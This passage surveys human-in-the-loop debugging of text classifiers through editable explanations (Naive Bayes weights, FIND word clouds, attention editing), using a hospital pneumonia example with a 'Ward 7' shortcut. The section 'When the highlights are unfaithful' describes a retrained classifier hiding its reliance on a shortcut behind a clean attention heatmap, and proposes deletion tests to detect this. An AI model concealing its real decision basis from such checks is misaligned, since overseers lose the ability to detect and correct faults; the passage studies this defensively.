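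In a text classifier with a mixing encoder, the counterfactual score has the same weakness as the heatmap. If the encoder has copied the signal from "Ward 7" to another position, setting the weight at "Ward 7" to zero barely changes the prediction, so the tool would rank the ward's name near the bottom of the list. A better score for text would come from deleting or replacing the word and running the whole classifier again.

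### Editing a parameter or editing a highlight

Early debugging tools mostly used Naive Bayes, where a person can correct the classifier itself. With two labels, the classifier adds up one number for each word w:

log odds = log [P(pneumonia) / P(other)] + Σ log [P(w | pneumonia) / P(w | other)]

Suppose the starting value is −2, "fever" adds 1, "cough" adds 0.8 and "Ward 7", treated as one word, adds 3. The total is 2.8, which gives a probability of 0.94. A doctor who sees these numbers as a bar chart can drag the bar for "Ward 7" to zero, which changes the total to −0.2 and the probability to 0.45. The prediction for this patient is now less certain because the classifier has less evidence, but the ward's name no longer affects the prediction for this note or any other.

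Kulesza and colleagues let people edit Naive Bayes weights through bar charts in studies from 2009 and 2015. Smith-Renner and colleagues (2020) let people change the weights indirectly, by marking words as evidence for a label. Each mark raised the word's weight for that label by 20 per cent and lowered it for the other label by the same amount. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni point out that nobody knows why 20 per cent worked or whether another figure would work better.

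Even an exact edit may not remove a shortcut. If the notes from Ward 7 usually name the same consultant, that name keeps its own weight and still pushes the prediction towards pneumonia. The doctor can at least find the name in the list and remove it too.

Post-hoc explanations lack this direct connection, but the developer can still choose an update that acts on the model's inputs or internal features. FIND, a tool by Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), displays the features that a convolutional text classifier has learned as word clouds. People judge which features are irrelevant, and the tool disables those and retrains the classifier to use only the rest.

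| Tool | What people see | What the update changes |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes editors | The weight of each word | That weight |
| Ribeiro and colleagues' loop | LIME's word scores | The words in the training texts |
| FIND | Word clouds for learned features | The features available to the classifier |
| Cho and colleagues' editor | Attention on question words and columns | The training target for attention |

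Editing attention is less reliable than deleting words from the training texts or disabling features with FIND. All three methods can go wrong if the explanation is misleading. An inaccurate LIME score could lead people to delete a harmless word or overlook a harmful one, a misleading word cloud in FIND could make them disable the wrong feature, and a wrong attention highlight can misdirect their correction. But once people have deleted the right word, the retrained classifier can't learn from it, and a disabled feature can no longer affect the prediction. A right correction to attention can still fail to change what the classifier relies on.

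FIND worked better on obvious bugs, such as gender bias in detecting abusive language, than on subtler ones, such as applying a sentiment classifier to reviews of a different type of product. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni cite Lakkaraju and colleagues' remark that the tests in such studies are often too easy or unrealistic. For instance, a developer could remove some of the bugs with simple preprocessing, such as stripping punctuation.

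### When the highlights are unfaithful

The hospital might give its doctors a tool for editing the classifier's attention. If the classifier relies on "Ward 7" but the heatmap highlights "fever" and "cough", the doctors will see nothing to correct. The attention they approve may even become a training target. Because the classifier's attention already matches that target, the penalty is close to zero and retraining does not fix the reliance on "Ward 7".

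Doctors could also waste time correcting a highlight that does no harm. An encoder might store the signal from "fever" at the next word, "since", and attention would then highlight "since". The classifier would still be using the right evidence, although the heatmap would look wrong. Moving the highlight to "fever" may make the heatmap easier to read, but it wouldn't improve the classifier's use of evidence.

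The most deceptive outcome begins with a correct highlight. The heatmap shades "Ward 7", a doctor moves the weight to "fever", and the developer retrains the classifier. As with the gender words in Pruthi and colleagues' experiment, the classifier may learn to hide its reliance instead of giving it up. These invented figures show two possible results for the same note:

| | Before the correction | After, reliance removed | After, reliance hidden |
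|---|---|---|---|
| Attention on "Ward 7" | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Probability of pneumonia | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Probability without the ward's name | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.45 |

The doctor would see a clean heatmap in both cases. This is especially harmful in a repeated loop, because people use the heatmap both to find the fault and to decide when they have fixed it. They would stop after the first round, and the next person to inspect the classifier would be less likely to find the fault than they were.

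A deletion test shows whether the reliance on the ward's name is hidden or gone. Removing the name still lowers the probability by 0.49 when the reliance is hidden, but by only 0.02 when it is gone (last row). The developer should run this test before and after the update, on many unedited notes. Replacing the name with another ward's name is a useful second test.

The developer also needs test data in which the shortcut fails, such as notes from another hospital or from pneumonia patients on other wards. On the original test notes, a model that uses the shortcut can score higher, because the ward's name predicts pneumonia there too. Stacey and colleagues used such test sets, and their control with shuffled targets would be just as useful for an attention editor. Another control should give people the same amount of time to correct labels instead of attention.

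The table-question studies include some tests that do not rely on attention. In the 2019 tool, a user can reword a question and compare the answers. Changing "What's" to "What is" in a question about a sports draft changed the network's answer from 56 to none. In *Adversarial TableQA*, Cho and colleagues also changed table values without affecting the right answers, and Neural Operator's accuracy fell only from 80.3 to 80.1 per cent. They did not run this test on a version trained without the correct cells, so the result doesn't show that supervising attention made the network robust.

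The network's design can also limit the damage. Kanchinadam and colleagues' network has no encoder that could move a signal between sentences. If a network does have one, the developer could freeze it and retrain only the attention layer. This would stop the encoder from moving the signal in response to the correction, but any signal it had already copied would remain.

### The people who give feedback

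An attention editor also depends on people's ability to judge the weights. Ghai and colleagues, cited by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, found that people, especially those without expertise, are poor at adjusting the numbers in an explanation. They tend to correct the few words that differ most from their expectations and ignore the rest. Softmax weights make precise adjustment even harder, because raising one word's weight lowers the others. For example, someone who raises the weight of "fever" from 0.2 to 0.6 also halves the total weight of the other words, from 0.8 to 0.4, which they may not intend.

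Cho and colleagues and Choi and colleagues ask people to drag a highlight or mark a word, which avoids false precision but leaves the developer to decide how to turn a mark into a number. Heo and colleagues also let people answer "I don't know". This suits attention because a person can know that "fever" is evidence of pneumonia without knowing how much weight a network should give a comma. Corrections can also conflict, and corrections that each improve one prediction can together make the classifier worse overall. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommend combining feedback from several people and letting them check it before the classifier is updated.

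People generally want to do more than confirm or correct labels. Participants in Smith-Renner and colleagues' study were most frustrated when they saw explanations but could not respond to them. Explanations of a poor model lowered trust, and being able to give feedback restored some of it. Other research found that trust falls when an explanation shows that a model made correct predictions for the wrong reasons. A tool for editing attention could therefore restore trust by making the heatmap look more reasonable, even if the classifier had not improved.

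Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, tested how giving feedback affects people when the model never changes. Participants saw a Naive Bayes classifier sort textbook passages into history and computer science, along with the five words that contributed most to each prediction. One group only reviewed the output, a second corrected the predicted label and rated the words, and a third also edited the word list. Both feedback groups believed that the classifier learned from their answers during a 45-second pause between rounds, but it stayed the same, with 80 per cent accuracy in all three rounds.

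Among 144 crowd workers, the kind of feedback did not significantly affect trust or estimates of accuracy, but the estimates rose each round in all three groups. Honeycutt and colleagues repeated the experiment with 94 computer science students and varied the order of the passages. The students' estimates also rose between the first and last rounds, and they rated the highlighted words as more relevant by the end. Even people in the group that gave no feedback, who had no reason to expect an update, thought the classifier had improved.

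In an experiment on finding faces in photographs, by contrast, participants thought the system got worse over time, and those who corrected the boxes around faces perceived a greater decline than those who only marked each result as right or wrong. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the results differed because choosing relevant words feels more subjective than correcting an obvious mistake. They did not vary subjectivity within one task, so other differences, such as the word lists, could also explain the contrast. In a 2020 study with the same face detector, they found that giving feedback lowered trust, but they found no significant effect in the expanded version.

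For attention editing, the rising estimates matter more than the mixed results on trust. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni advise developers to show users how the model has improved after each update. A tool that does this should display measured results on texts that nobody edited, because people may see progress in a classifier that has not changed.
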